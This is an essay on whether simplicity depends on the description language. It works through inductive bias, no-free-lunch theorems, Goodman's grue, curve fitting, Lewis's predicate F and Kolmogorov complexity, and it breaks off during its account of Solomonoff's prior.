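# Whether simplicity depends on language, and whether people and artificial learners judge it differently

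## What it means to call one hypothesis simpler than another

Any finite set of observations fits more than one hypothesis. Scientists, statisticians and people in everyday life mostly choose the simplest one that fits. This preference is called Occam's (or Ockham's) razor, after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, but it predates him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, Aristotle already favoured the demonstration with fewer postulates, and Newton later put a version of the principle at the head of his rules of reasoning in the *Principia*.

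People use "simplest" to refer to several different properties of a hypothesis. One of these, the hypothesis's written length, depends on the language it is written in. A person and a computer program might also rank hypotheses differently by simplicity, in which case they could reach different conclusions from the same examples.

### Underdetermination and inductive bias

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through a small example about breakfast. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, so there are eight possible bowls. Someone wants a rule for which bowls are tasty. Suppose she has tried the four cold ones and the two that are hot and dull, and disliked all six. The remaining two are both hot and bright; one reeks and the other doesn't. Four complete rules still fit everything she has tasted:

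- no bowl is tasty;
- a bowl is tasty if it is hot and bright;
- a bowl is tasty if it is hot, bright and reeking;
- a bowl is tasty if it is hot, bright and not reeking.

The six labels fit all four equally well, a situation philosophers call underdetermination. The taster could end it by trying the last two bowls, but in realistic problems the untried cases vastly outnumber the tried ones. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that with n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m observations, k^(n−m) functions fit the observations, and at every input not yet observed they split evenly among the k possible answers. With 19 inputs, 19 outputs and three observations, about 288 quintillion functions remain.

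So a learner that predicts anything about the last two bowls must use something besides the data. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this bias in 1980, and Gordon and desJardins quote his definition: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples. It is now usually called inductive bias, a neutral term for whatever makes a learner favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well.

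The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s, show that if all labellings count equally, every method of getting from data to a rule is on average no more accurate on unseen cases than a coin toss. The taster's eight bowls give a small example. She has labels for six of them, which leaves four possible ways to label the other two. Whichever of the four rules she picks, one of these labellings makes her right about both bowls, one makes her wrong about both, and two make her right about one, so her average error is one half. The same holds for every other set of six labels, and therefore across all 256 (2⁸) ways of labelling the bowls.

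In cross-validation, a standard practice, researchers hold back some data, test several candidate methods on it and keep the best. Nobody would choose to keep the worst instead, but Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that this procedure, called anti-cross-validation, beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it over the set of all problems.

This is a strong assumption, because if every labelling is equally likely, the six bowls already tasted carry no information about the other two. Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that this amounts to defining a universe in which learning is impossible, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert needs to justify the equal weighting and has not done so. Wolpert answers such objections by saying that he uses the weighting to compare algorithms and does not advocate it as a description of the world.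 In his view, an algorithm succeeds to the extent that it matches the problems it is actually applied to.

A weaker result holds without any weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where a different learner does well. This shows that every such learner has an inductive bias. Many standard algorithms also take as input a model that the user chooses, and then the bias is in the model.

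Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy version of evolution to argue that experience can sharpen a learner's bias, but that some bias has to be there at the start. In their example, each creature in an infinite population is hard-wired with one function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. A creature survives the day only if its output equals that day's input. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, so every survivor gets those three right. If the original population held all functions in equal numbers, the survivors do no better than chance on day four. They do better if functions that a simple circuit can compute were more common to begin with.

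### Description length and probability

The most precise way to state a bias towards simplicity is in terms of length. This requires a description language, which is a fixed set of basic symbols and rules for combining them to write hypotheses. A primitive is a basic symbol or operation that the language supplies without defining it. The description length of a hypothesis is the length of its shortest expression in the language.

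Take a language with the primitives "hot", "bright", "reeking", "and", "not" and "never". "Never" is one symbol long, "hot and bright" is three, "hot and bright and reeking" is five, and the last rule, with its "not", is six. That ranking from shortest to longest is a simplicity ordering. Now add a primitive "crisp" that means hot, bright and not reeking. The last rule drops from six symbols to one and ties for first place. (The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue" is the famous example of such a manoeuvre.)

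Theorists usually measure length in bits, the zeros and ones of a binary code, and use prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Anyone reading a stream of bits then knows where each codeword stops. One prefix code for the four surviving rules looks like this:

| Rule: a bowl is tasty if it is | Codeword | Length in bits | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (never) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
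| hot and bright | 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
| hot, bright and reeking | 110 | 3 | 1/8 |
| hot, bright and not reeking | 111 | 3 | 1/8 |

The last column follows from the one before it. Short codewords are scarce: once 0 stands for a rule, no other codeword may start with 0. High probabilities are scarce too, because they have to add up to one. As Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, observes, at most two hypotheses can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most four can have 1/4 or more, and at most eight can have 1/8 or more. The two kinds of scarcity match exactly. For any prefix code with lengths L(h) there is a probability distribution P with

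L(h) = −log₂ P(h), or equivalently P(h) = 2^(−L(h)),

and for any distribution there is a code, give or take a fraction of a bit for rounding. Three bits correspond to 1/8 because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. *Large-scale network motif analysis using compression* (2017) offers a way to picture it: feed random bits to the decoder until something comes out. With a fair coin for each bit, the chance of producing 110 is a half times a half times a half.

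Beliefs can also be translated into codes. A reasoner's prior is the probability she gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Suppose years of breakfasts have led the taster to give a probability of 1/2 to the rule that a good bowl is hot, bright and free of smell. If we assign that rule the codeword 0, her belief in it becomes a preference for the shortest description. Any prior can be expressed as a preference for short descriptions in some language, and Ebtekar and colleagues remark that "simplicity" then looks like a catch-all term for any preference. Sterkenburg (2026) makes the same point in *Solomonoff Induction*, writing that "simple" is relative to a choice of code lengths in exactly the way that "probable" is relative to a choice of distribution.

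The equal weighting behind the no-free-lunch theorems also corresponds to a code. If each of the 256 rules has probability 1/256, each has an 8-bit description, so no rule is simpler than any other under that code.

The lengths matter most when the evidence fits competing rules equally well. Suppose one rule is two bits shorter than another. A learner whose prior matches the code considers the shorter rule four times as probable before seeing the labels. If both rules fit all six labels perfectly, the ratio stays at four to one, and the learner's choice between them depends entirely on the prior.

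Grünwald stresses that using a code does not commit anyone to believing that nature draws its outcomes with the matching probabilities. He treats a preference for short descriptions as a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. It also matters when the code is chosen, because anyone who has seen the data can design a code that describes the observed outcome in one bit. The claim that a learner prefers simple hypotheses is therefore empty on its own, since some language will always make it true. It becomes testable when someone specifies the language before seeing the data.

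Specifying a language is also a bigger commitment than the table suggests. The table has a separate entry for each rule, but in a language where hypotheses share primitives, adding a word like "crisp" shortens every rule that uses the combination it stands for. Claiming that a learner has "crisp" as a primitive therefore has implications for many rules at once.

### Four properties that share the name

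Description length is only one sense of simplicity. Philosophers more often call a hypothesis simple when it posits few entities or causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this parsimony and distinguishes it from elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of a theory's principles. A gain in one often means a loss in the other. For example, astronomers posited Neptune before anyone had seen it, which added a planet but kept the laws of celestial mechanics simple.

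It is also unclear how to count entities. The hypothesis that twelve rabbits ruined a lawn involves many animals but only one kind of animal. If we count kinds, the total depends on how we divide the world into kinds, and it isn't obvious whether, for example, a new arrangement of known subatomic particles is a new kind. Counts of causes can conflict as well. In *Ockham's Razor*, Sober (2026) describes the long argument over whether chimpanzees understand what others see, in which both sides appeal to parsimony. A single mind-reading hypothesis covers many experiments, while the rival view needs a separate explanation based on learned behaviour for each one, though each of those explanations may involve a simpler process.

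Statisticians tend to judge a model's simplicity by counting its adjustable parameters, the numbers tuned to fit the data. A model with enough parameters can fit any data, but it often predicts new data badly. Hirotugu Akaike's 1973 formula for estimating predictive accuracy therefore weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters.

Counting parameters is a less objective measure of simplicity than it looks. In the evolution example, the three observations are that f maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, from the family a₁x + a₀. But when arithmetic wraps round at 19, x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits all three points, and it maps 0 to 9, whereas f(x) = x maps 0 to 0. This cubic belongs to the family x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Both families have two adjustable numbers and 361 members. Ebtekar and colleagues, who built the example, concede that the second family feels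 like cheating, because they took its fixed part from the data. But if someone already had that family in mind, the parameter count would give them no reason to prefer straight lines. The reason to prefer them is that the cubic family takes longer to write in ordinary algebra, which is an appeal to description length.

Counting parameters is a special case of measuring description length. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that if a computer stores each parameter in b bits, a model's description length is proportional to b times the number of parameters.

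The remaining property is ease, meaning how readily someone learns a hypothesis, holds it in mind or works with it. Henri Poincaré thought this was all most people meant by "simple." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity* quotes him as saying, "Everyone calls simple what he finds easy to understand, according to his habits." A shorter hypothesis isn't always easier, since a student may need weeks to absorb a short formula but only one hearing to follow a long, familiar story.

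### Three questions to keep apart

Sober (1998), in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, distinguishes two questions: what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, and why the difference should affect what anyone believes. The first question contains three others that are easy to confuse.

Whether simplicity depends on the description language is a question for logic and mathematics. According to *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, Mario Bunge argued in 1963 that the complexity of a theory depends entirely on the language that encodes it. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) proves a version of this for general-purpose computer languages. For any finite set of hypotheses, and any order of simplicity one chooses, some such language ranks them in that order. Defenders of a more objective notion appeal to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the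 shortest program that produces an object. Between any two of these languages, that length differs by at most a fixed amount, whatever the object.

Whether simplicity depends on the agent is a separate question. Ebtekar and colleagues list some ways to specify the text of *Hamlet*: the whole play, a compressed file if the reader has the program to unpack it, a one-line download command if the reader is online, or just the words "Text of Hamlet" if the reader knows the play by heart. *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance* (2012) defines the complexity of a situation relative to the observer, as the length of the shortest description that the observer can achieve. To describe something already encountered, the observer may need only its address in memory.

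Any prior corresponds to some code, so we can always describe a difference between two agents as a difference between their languages. This description explains nothing unless there is independent evidence about what primitives each agent has, what it remembers, or how it searches for hypotheses. Two people with the same vocabulary might still settle on different rules because one of them stops searching sooner.

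The third question is whether people and artificial learners in fact rank hypotheses differently by simplicity, and only experiments can answer it. The answers to the other two questions don't settle it, because two agents with quite different primitives could still agree on every hypothesis that comes up in practice, and two with the same primitives could disagree. A direct test would give both kinds of learner the same incomplete evidence, like the six bowls, and record which of the rules that fit the evidence each one applies to the other two bowls.

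## How a change of vocabulary changes which hypothesis is simplest

When the taster added "crisp" to her language, a six-symbol rule shrank to one symbol. Someone could object that this is cheating, because "crisp" only abbreviates several ordinary words. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave an example of two languages whose speakers can each make this objection to the other's vocabulary.

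### Grue and bleen

Pick a date t that is still in the future, say the start of 2100. Goodman's two invented colour words work like this:

- x is grue if and only if either someone examines x before t and x is green, or nobody examines x before t and x is blue.
- x is bleen if and only if either someone examines x before t and x is blue, or nobody examines x before t and x is green.

Nothing has to change colour in order to be grue. An emerald that a jeweller examines today is grue because it is green, and it will still be both in 2101. An emerald that nobody digs up until 2101 is grue only if it is blue. (Some later authors use a version in which a grue object is green until 2100 and blue afterwards. The argument is the same.)

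Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colors for every emerald mined after 2100.

The natural response is that the green hypothesis is simpler, and in English it is. Suppose the primitives are "green", "blue", "examined-before-t", "and", "or" and "not". Then green takes one symbol, while grue takes eight: "examined-before-t and green or not examined-before-t and blue". But now imagine a community that grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as its primitives. Its members would have to define our words:

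- x is green if and only if either someone examines x before t and x is grue, or nobody examines x before t and x is bleen.
- x is blue if and only if either someone examines x before t and x is bleen, or nobody examines x before t and x is grue.

| Colour in English | Someone examines it before t | Nobody examines it before t |
|---|---|---|
| green | grue | bleen |
| blue | bleen | grue |

In this community's language, grue takes one symbol and green takes eight, and green's definition is the one that switches at an arbitrary date. Goodman concluded that we beg the question if we reject grue because its definition contains a date or an "or", since that is true in English but not in the other language. The two pairs of definitions also have the same form, so swapping the words turns one pair into the other. An argument based only on the form of the definitions therefore can't give a reason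 to prefer either vocabulary.

Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives us some reason to expect the next piece to conduct it, whereas finding that one man in a room is a third son gives us no reason to expect the same of the man beside him. David Hume had asked in the eighteenth century what entitles us to expect past regularities to continue. Goodman observed that we can't expect all of them to continue, because the green regularity and the grue regularity lead to incompatible predictions. His "new riddle of induction" is to say which predicates are projectible, and why.

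Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, argues that the problem is wider than philosophers have recognised and affects any account, formal or informal, of how to draw conclusions from evidence. He reasons that statements of evidence do not contain enough information to favour some conclusions over others. Appealing to simplicity does not avoid the problem, because simplicity also varies with the vocabulary, as the symbol counts above show. The American philosopher W. V. Quine expected this, writing that simplicity, whatever it is, should be "relative to the texture of a conceptual scheme".

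### Straight lines that bend

Grue is an artificial word, but working scientists face the same kind of choice whenever they decide what to plot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* calls curve-fitting the most common illustration of how scientists rely on simplicity, and in curve-fitting, choosing variables corresponds to choosing a vocabulary.

On a plot of y against x, the law y = e^x, where e is about 2.718, is a curve that climbs more and more steeply. On a plot of the natural logarithm of y against x, the same law is a straight line, because ln(e^x) = x. The same change of axes turns the straight line y = 1 + 1.718x into the curve ln y = ln(1 + 1.718x).

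| x | y on the line | y on the exponential | ln y on the line | ln y on the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.44 | 7.39 | 1.49 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.15 | 20.09 | 1.82 | 3 |

Suppose a researcher has measurements only at x = 0 and x = 1, which both laws fit perfectly. If she plots y and extends the straight line through her two points, she predicts y = 4.44 at x = 2. If she plots ln y instead and does the same, she predicts y = 7.39. She uses the same data and the same rule ("choose the straight line") both times. Graham Priest pointed out in 1976 that re-expressing the variables loses no information about the data but can change which curve is simplest, and so change the prediction.

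Both choices of variable are reasonable. Norton points out in *The Material Theory of Induction* that we can compare cars by their speed or by the time they take to cover a fixed distance, and that fitting the same family of curves to each will generally give different results. Engineers measure loudness in decibels, which are logarithms of a sound's power, and astronomers also use a logarithmic scale for the brightness of stars.

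Norton also shows that changing the variable can lead to very poor predictions. He simulated data from the law y = x with very little noise, then replaced x with z, the angle whose sine is x. In the new variable the true law is y = sin z, which no polynomial can match exactly. He fitted polynomials up to the fourth degree. All of them followed the data closely over the sampled range, from x = 0 to x = 0.9, but went wrong as soon as he extended them past it.

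Norton thinks the right variables depend on facts about the process under study. If a signal fades because the medium absorbs it, the logarithm of its intensity falls in a straight line with distance. If it fades because it spreads out in space, the logarithm of its intensity falls in a straight line with the logarithm of distance, with a slope of −2. A physicist who knows which process is at work knows which variables to plot. According to Norton, she is then relying on that knowledge of physics, and "choose the simplest curve" is shorthand for it.

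I think this describes good practice accurately, but Goodman's riddle also applies to the physicist's background knowledge. The physicist learned from earlier observations that media absorb signals, and those observations also fitted a grue-like rival hypothesis in which absorption works differently after 2100.

### Does counting parameters escape the problem?

In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober defended a measure of simplicity that looks less dependent on how we draw the graph. They measured the simplicity of a family of curves by its number of adjustable parameters, and they justified this with Akaike's formula for predictive accuracy:

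AIC = −2 ln L + 2K

Here L is the likelihood of the data under the family's best-fitting member, and K is the number of adjustable parameters. Lower scores are better, so an extra parameter improves the score only if it raises ln L by more than one.

Scott DeVito objected in 1997 that the number of parameters is a matter of convention. In English, "all emeralds are green" has no parameters, while "all emeralds are grue" contains a hidden date. In the grue language, the green hypothesis contains the hidden date instead. Since the two hypotheses fit equally well, DeVito argued, Akaike's formula would favour green for English speakers and grue for speakers of the grue language. In his second example, a change of coordinates turns a family of parabolas into a family of straight lines and vice versa.

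Forster replied in 1999 that a parameter is adjustable only if changing its value picks out a different member of the family. The definition of grue fixes the date at 2100, so each hypothesis is a family with one member, and K is zero for both in either language. If we instead let the date take any value θ, every θ later than the last observation fits the data equally well. Fitting θ to the data therefore can't move it towards an accidental value, which is the kind of error that Akaike's formula corrects for. Forster accepted that the formula doesn't apply to every problem of this kind, and so gives no reason to prefer green to grue.

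Forster argued that "the number of adjustable parameters" is a loose name for a quantity in Akaike's theorem that stays the same however we describe the families of curves. The exponential example supports part of this. The family y = a + bx has two adjustable numbers. Rewritten in terms of ln y, it becomes ln y = ln(a + bx), which looks more complicated but contains the same curves and still has two adjustable numbers. Nesting doesn't change either, since the straight lines belong to the larger family y = a + bx + cx² however we relabel the variables.

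How well each curve fits the data also stays the same, but only if we translate our assumptions about measurement error along with the curves. If errors in y have the same typical size everywhere, then errors in ln y are larger where y is small. A researcher who switches to ln y and assumes its errors have the same typical size everywhere has changed her hypothesis as well as her vocabulary, and the changed hypothesis may give her a different best curve.

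A change of variables can turn a straight line into a curve, but it doesn't change how many adjustable numbers a family has. The exponential family y = ae^(bx) has two in both vocabularies, as does the family of lines. With only the two measurements above, the formula gives both families the same score, so there is no ranking for a change of variables to reverse. With more measurements, the quality of fit would usually decide between them.

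A researcher also has to choose which families to compare, and I think DeVito's objection holds here. He argued that we can't know before experience which family a given curve belongs to. The curve y = 2x² + 3x − 5 belongs to the family of all parabolas, which has three adjustable parameters, and to a family that contains only itself, which has none. Forster and Sober had already raised this difficulty in their 1994 paper, calling it the sub-family problem. They replied that Akaike's framework, properly understood, rules out building such families ad hoc. Their reply stops a researcher from fitting a curve first and then declaring it a family of one, but it doesn't help her choose between lines and exponentials when she has good reasons to consider both.

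Bonk (2023), in *Functionspaces, simplicity and curve fitting*, doubts that the number of parameters measures simplicity in the first place. Biologists who study the growth of female salmon compare these two formulas for length L at time t:

L(t) = L∞[1 − exp(−k(t − t₀))]

L(t) = L∞ exp(−exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Both have the same adjustable parameters but don't look equally simple, so the apparent difference must come from something else in their structure. It also isn't always clear how to count parameters. The product ab in y = ab/r² could count as one or two. Mathematically, we can replace it with a single number, but if a and b are the masses of two bodies, as in Newton's law of gravity, a physicist has good reason to keep them separate.

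Other writers replace the parameter count with a length. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy, in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, measure a theory's simplicity by the length of a message in a suitable code, and one advantage they claim over Akaike's formula is that their method is statistically invariant. Someone still has to choose the code, though. (Using the length of a computer program is the most ambitious attempt to avoid that choice.)

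### Lewis's predicate F

Treating "grue" as a basic term changes which of two hypotheses is simpler. David Lewis showed in his 1983 paper *New Work for a Theory of Universals* that choosing suitable basic terms can make any theory as simple as we like.

Lewis wanted to know what makes some regularities laws of nature and others accidents. Building on John Stuart Mill and Frank Ramsey, he considered all the true systems of statements about the world. Some are simple but leave most things out, and others cover a great deal but take a long time to write down. The laws are the regularities that belong to the system with the best balance of simplicity and information.

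He then raised a problem for his own account. For any system S, however complicated, we can define a predicate F that applies to everything in a possible world where S is true, and to nothing in a world where S is false. If we treat F as a primitive, we don't have to spell out its definition. "Everything is F" is then true in exactly the worlds where S is true, so it has the same content as S, but it is about as short as a sentence can be.

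If this is allowed, simplicity no longer has to be balanced against strength. We can let S be a complete description of the actual world and state it in three words. Every regularity, including the accidental ones, then follows from S and counts as a law. Lewis thought this had to be wrong, so he restricted the vocabulary in which competing systems may be stated.

F seems to me useless as a word, because nobody could tell whether a thing is F without already knowing whether S is true. But that limits how speakers can use the word and doesn't affect the length of a sentence. Anyone who rejects F for this reason is using a criterion in addition to description length.

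Some philosophers think the problem is less serious than Lewis thought. Urbaniak and Leuridan, in *Challenging Lewis's challenge to the best system account of lawhood*, argue that it can be met without either Lewis's restriction or making laws relative to a choice of vocabulary. Wheeler (2016), in *Simplicity, Language-Dependency and the Best System Account of Laws*, agrees that a system's simplicity depends on its language, but hopes to avoid Lewis's restriction by interpreting simplicity as compression. This proposal faces the same question as message length, since how far a description compresses depends on the code.

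### Which vocabulary should count?

Most people who have replied to Goodman accept that simplicity needs a privileged vocabulary, but they disagree about what privileges it. Some point to the world, some to how people have used words, and others to how the reasoner is built.

Rudolf Carnap answered Goodman in 1947, when Goodman had published only an early form of the puzzle. Carnap divided properties according to whether we can express them without naming particular individuals, which in his system stand for positions in space and time. "Blue" is purely qualitative, "located at position a" is purely positional, and "red and not located at a" is mixed. He tentatively proposed that purely qualitative properties are projectible and purely positional ones are not, and he left the mixed ones for further study. A stricter version rules out every predicate that refers to a time or place.

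However, if we start from grue, the definition of green refers to a time. Carnap could respond that he required the primitives of his language to stand for simple properties, which nobody can analyse into simpler parts. But then this requirement, rather than the ban on dates, excludes grue, and it does so only if green really is simple and grue is not. That is a claim about the world, and grue speakers dispute it.

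Richard Swinburne offered a better test. Someone in a sealed room with an emerald and no calendar can tell whether it is green, but she can't tell whether it is grue unless she knows whether t has passed. This breaks the symmetry between the two words because it depends on how people apply them rather than how they define them. But it also bases the preference for "green" on a fact about the observer rather than the world. A creature whose eyes were wired to an internal clock might see at a glance that an emerald was grue but have to check the date before calling it green.

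Goodman's own solution appeals to usage. English speakers have used "green" in many predictions, and nobody has seriously used "grue" in any. Goodman called this history entrenchment and proposed that when two predicates conflict, we should use the better entrenched one in our predictions. Bonk extends the idea to mathematics. He argues that scientists' judgements of simplicity track how often a family of functions has worked in the past. Electrical engineers now regard sines and cosines as simple because those functions have described so many oscillations. On this view, any family of functions could have come to seem simple if nature and scientific practice had been different.

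Entrenchment explains why we prefer "green" to "grue" better than it justifies the preference. Every successful prediction made with "green" before t would have been equally successful with "grue", so past success gives no reason to prefer "green" beyond the fact that people happened to use it. A community that had always used "grue" could cite its own record and would be just as entitled to expect blue emeralds after 2100. Bonk's version does better where the evidence already distinguishes between the candidates, as it does for lines and tenth-degree polynomials, but it has the same weakness as Goodman's where two families agree on everything observed so far.

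Lewis instead let the world determine which vocabulary is allowed. He used "property" so broadly that any class of things, however arbitrary, corresponds to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* quotes him as saying that properties "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well". A small minority, the perfectly natural properties, make things genuinely similar and give them their causal powers. Lewis required the primitives in a system's axioms to refer only to these. This rules out F and would presumably rule out grue. He thought that defining the simplicity of a formulation would still be difficult, but no longer hopeless.

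If Lewis is right, there is a fact about which hypothesis is simplest, and speakers of the grue language may be wrong about it. The main difficulty is finding out which hypothesis that is. Lewis said that physicists discover laws and natural properties together. They posited the quark colours, for example, because without them they could find no satisfactory system of laws. But physicists judge a system partly by its simplicity, which they have to assess in the vocabulary they already have. Physicists who grew up with "grue" could follow the same method and arrive at a different list of natural properties. Natural properties might therefore determine which hypothesis is simplest without helping a reasoner who doesn't yet know what they are.

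The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, building on Quine's work on similarity, tried to find the privileged vocabulary in perception. As Hernández Conde describes the framework in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, points stand for objects, regions stand for properties or concepts, and closer points stand for more similar objects. The space of colours has three dimensions, hue, saturation and brightness, and psychologists can construct it from people's judgements about which colours look alike. Gärdenfors's criterion is that a natural property corresponds to a convex region, which is one that contains every point between any two of its points. Green meets this criterion because any colour between two shades of green is also green.

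To test grue, we have to add a dimension for the date on which someone first examines the object. A green object first examined one day before t and a blue object first examined nine days after t are both grue. One fifth of the way from the first to the second is an object first examined one day after t, with a hue that is still green. A green object first examined after t is bleen, not grue. Grue fails the test because its region has a gap between the two grue objects.

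This result depends on which space we use, although it looks like the asymmetry that Goodman said we couldn't find. If grue speakers draw their own space, in which all grue things are close together whatever the date, green has the gap under the same two-point test. Mormann (1993) connects the search for natural predicates with a much older dispute about geometry, over whether the distances in a space are a matter of fact or of convention.

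Gärdenfors can answer that we aren't free to choose the space, because people's similarity judgements determine it. I find this the most convincing of the four replies as an explanation of why people project "green", but it explains much less about why they should. Scholz (2023), in *Conceptual Spaces*, distinguishes between the task of sorting good predicates from bad ones and the larger question of what justifies our inferences. Convexity in a human similarity space is an answer to the first. Emeralds need not match the way people see colour, although natural selection may have kept our sense of similarity roughly in line with the world.

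The criterion is also hard to apply to predicates like "has electric charge", since nobody perceives charge and the relevant space has to come from physics. Where it does apply, it makes projectibility depend on how an agent judges similarity. Two agents who judged similarity differently could both follow Gärdenfors's rule, look at the same emeralds and make opposite predictions about the next one.

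## Program length and the limits of the invariance theorem

Each example so far used a small vocabulary, either a few colour words or a choice of axes for a graph. General-purpose programming languages are different because a programmer can define any term that another such language has and hers lacks. She can define "grue", for example, in a few lines. So it seems that the choice of primitives can't change a program's length by more than the length of the missing definitions. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently turned this idea into the invariance theorem. The theorem is the main reason to think that simplicity is more than a matter of vocabulary, but it guarantees surprisingly little about which of two hypotheses is simpler.

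### The interpreter argument

Here, a computer reads one string of bits, its program, and writes another, its output. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program written for any other computer, given a suitable interpreter, which is itself a program. A laptop, for example, needs a Python interpreter to run Python programs.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on a universal machine A, written K_A(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes A output x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because very few such records have a program much shorter than the record. A hypothesis also has a complexity if we write out its predictions as a string.

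Let B be another universal machine. The invariance theorem states that there is a number c such that, for every string x,

K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c.

The proof is short:

1. Take the shortest program p that makes A output x. Its length is K_A(x).
2. Write an interpreter that makes B behave like A, and call its length c.
3. Give B the interpreter followed by p. B now does what A would do with p, so it outputs x.
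4. The combined program is K_A(x) + c bits long, so the shortest program for x on B can't be longer than that.

The same interpreter works for every x, so c, the translation constant from A to B, doesn't depend on x. An interpreter in the other direction gives a second constant, d, with K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + d. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, where a single number limits how much the complexity of any string can differ between the two languages.

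The third step assumes that B can read p unchanged. The same notes describe a universal machine that can't, because it accepts programs only as rows of ones, with the number of ones encoding the program. A 20-bit program can then take about a million ones, and no fixed constant bounds the difference. The theorem applies only to universal machines without this kind of restriction.

### What the theorem guarantees about order

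Suppose hypothesis h₁ is simpler than h₂ on machine A. On B, h₁ can be at most c bits longer than it is on A, and h₂ can be at most d bits shorter:

K_B(h₁) ≤ K_A(h₁) + c

K_B(h₂) ≥ K_A(h₂) − d

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

K_B(h₂) − K_B(h₁) ≥ [K_A(h₂) − K_A(h₁)] − (c + d).

So h₁ is guaranteed to be simpler on B too only if the difference in program length between the two hypotheses on A is larger than the sum of the two translation constants.

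Suppose h₁ takes 40 bits on A and h₂ takes 60, and each interpreter is 1,000 bits long. The gap is 20 bits, but the theorem guarantees the same ordering on B only if the gap exceeds 2,000. For B, it implies only that h₁ takes at most 1,040 bits and h₂ at most 1,060, so h₁ could take 1,040 bits and h₂ only 5.

It is easy to build a machine that reverses the order, and it doesn't take long interpreters. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes the trick, which is to copy an existing machine and reserve one very short program for a favourite string. Let B work like this:

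- if the program is 0, output h₂;
- if the program starts with 1, do whatever A would do with the rest.

B is universal, because it can run every program for A with one extra bit added. But on B, h₂ takes 1 bit and h₁ takes 41. The constant c is 1, and d is at least 59 because an interpreter for B on A must contain the information needed to produce h₂.

The trick also works for longer lists. We can put four hypotheses in any order by giving them the programs 0, 10, 110 and 1110, and putting 1111 before every ordinary program for A. This is one way to see why Muhlstein's result holds that, for any ranking of a finite set, some general-purpose language produces that ranking. For a hundred hypotheses, the prefix adds 100 bits to every ordinary program.

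Such machines look contrived. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's supposition in 1965 that reasonable machines would give estimates differing by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits is small for a long book, but too large for the taster's rules about oatmeal. A program can just list a rule's labels for the eight bowls, so no rule needs much more than eight bits. No two rules can then differ by hundreds of bits, and the theorem doesn't settle which rule in any pair is simpler. For this reason, *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the dependence on the machine a fundamental problem for short sequences.

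### Long sequences and single strings

In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg distinguishes two ways to read the theorem. On the first, we fix two machines and examine longer and longer sequences. If neither constant exceeds 1,000 bits, the machines differ by at most 0.1 bits per symbol on a sequence of 10,000 symbols, and by at most 0.001 on a sequence of a million. Their values for complexity per symbol therefore converge, and in this sense the choice of machine stops mattering.

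On the second reading, we start with one particular sequence and can choose the machines after seeing it, as in the example with h₂. The difference between the sequence's complexity on one machine and on another "can be literally anything".

In his doctoral dissertation, *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) finds the first reading in Kolmogorov's writings and thinks many people in the field understand complexity this way. This reading does support some firm distinctions. A row of t zeros needs only about log₂ t bits, enough to specify t, while t coin tosses need about t bits, and for large t changing the machine cannot remove the difference. Researchers in algorithmic information theory therefore prove theorems that hold for every universal machine, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains, and treat the choice between machines as largely insignificant.

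But a reasoner choosing between two particular hypotheses is in the second situation. The hypotheses don't get longer, so the constant never becomes small by comparison. Dividing by the length of the data doesn't help either, because she wants to know which hypothesis has the shorter program, and the constant can determine that.

### Solomonoff's prior

What does grow is the evidence, and defenders of program length rely on this. Their argument uses a prior that Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Imagine feeding a universal machine A with random bits, one fair coin toss at a time. Solomonoff's prior for a string x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

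M_A(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that make A output a string beginning with x,

where we count each program only up to the bit that completes x. Short programs contribute most, and a string also gains probability if many different programs produce it. To predict the next bit after x, we compare the probabilities of x followed by 0 and x followed by 1.

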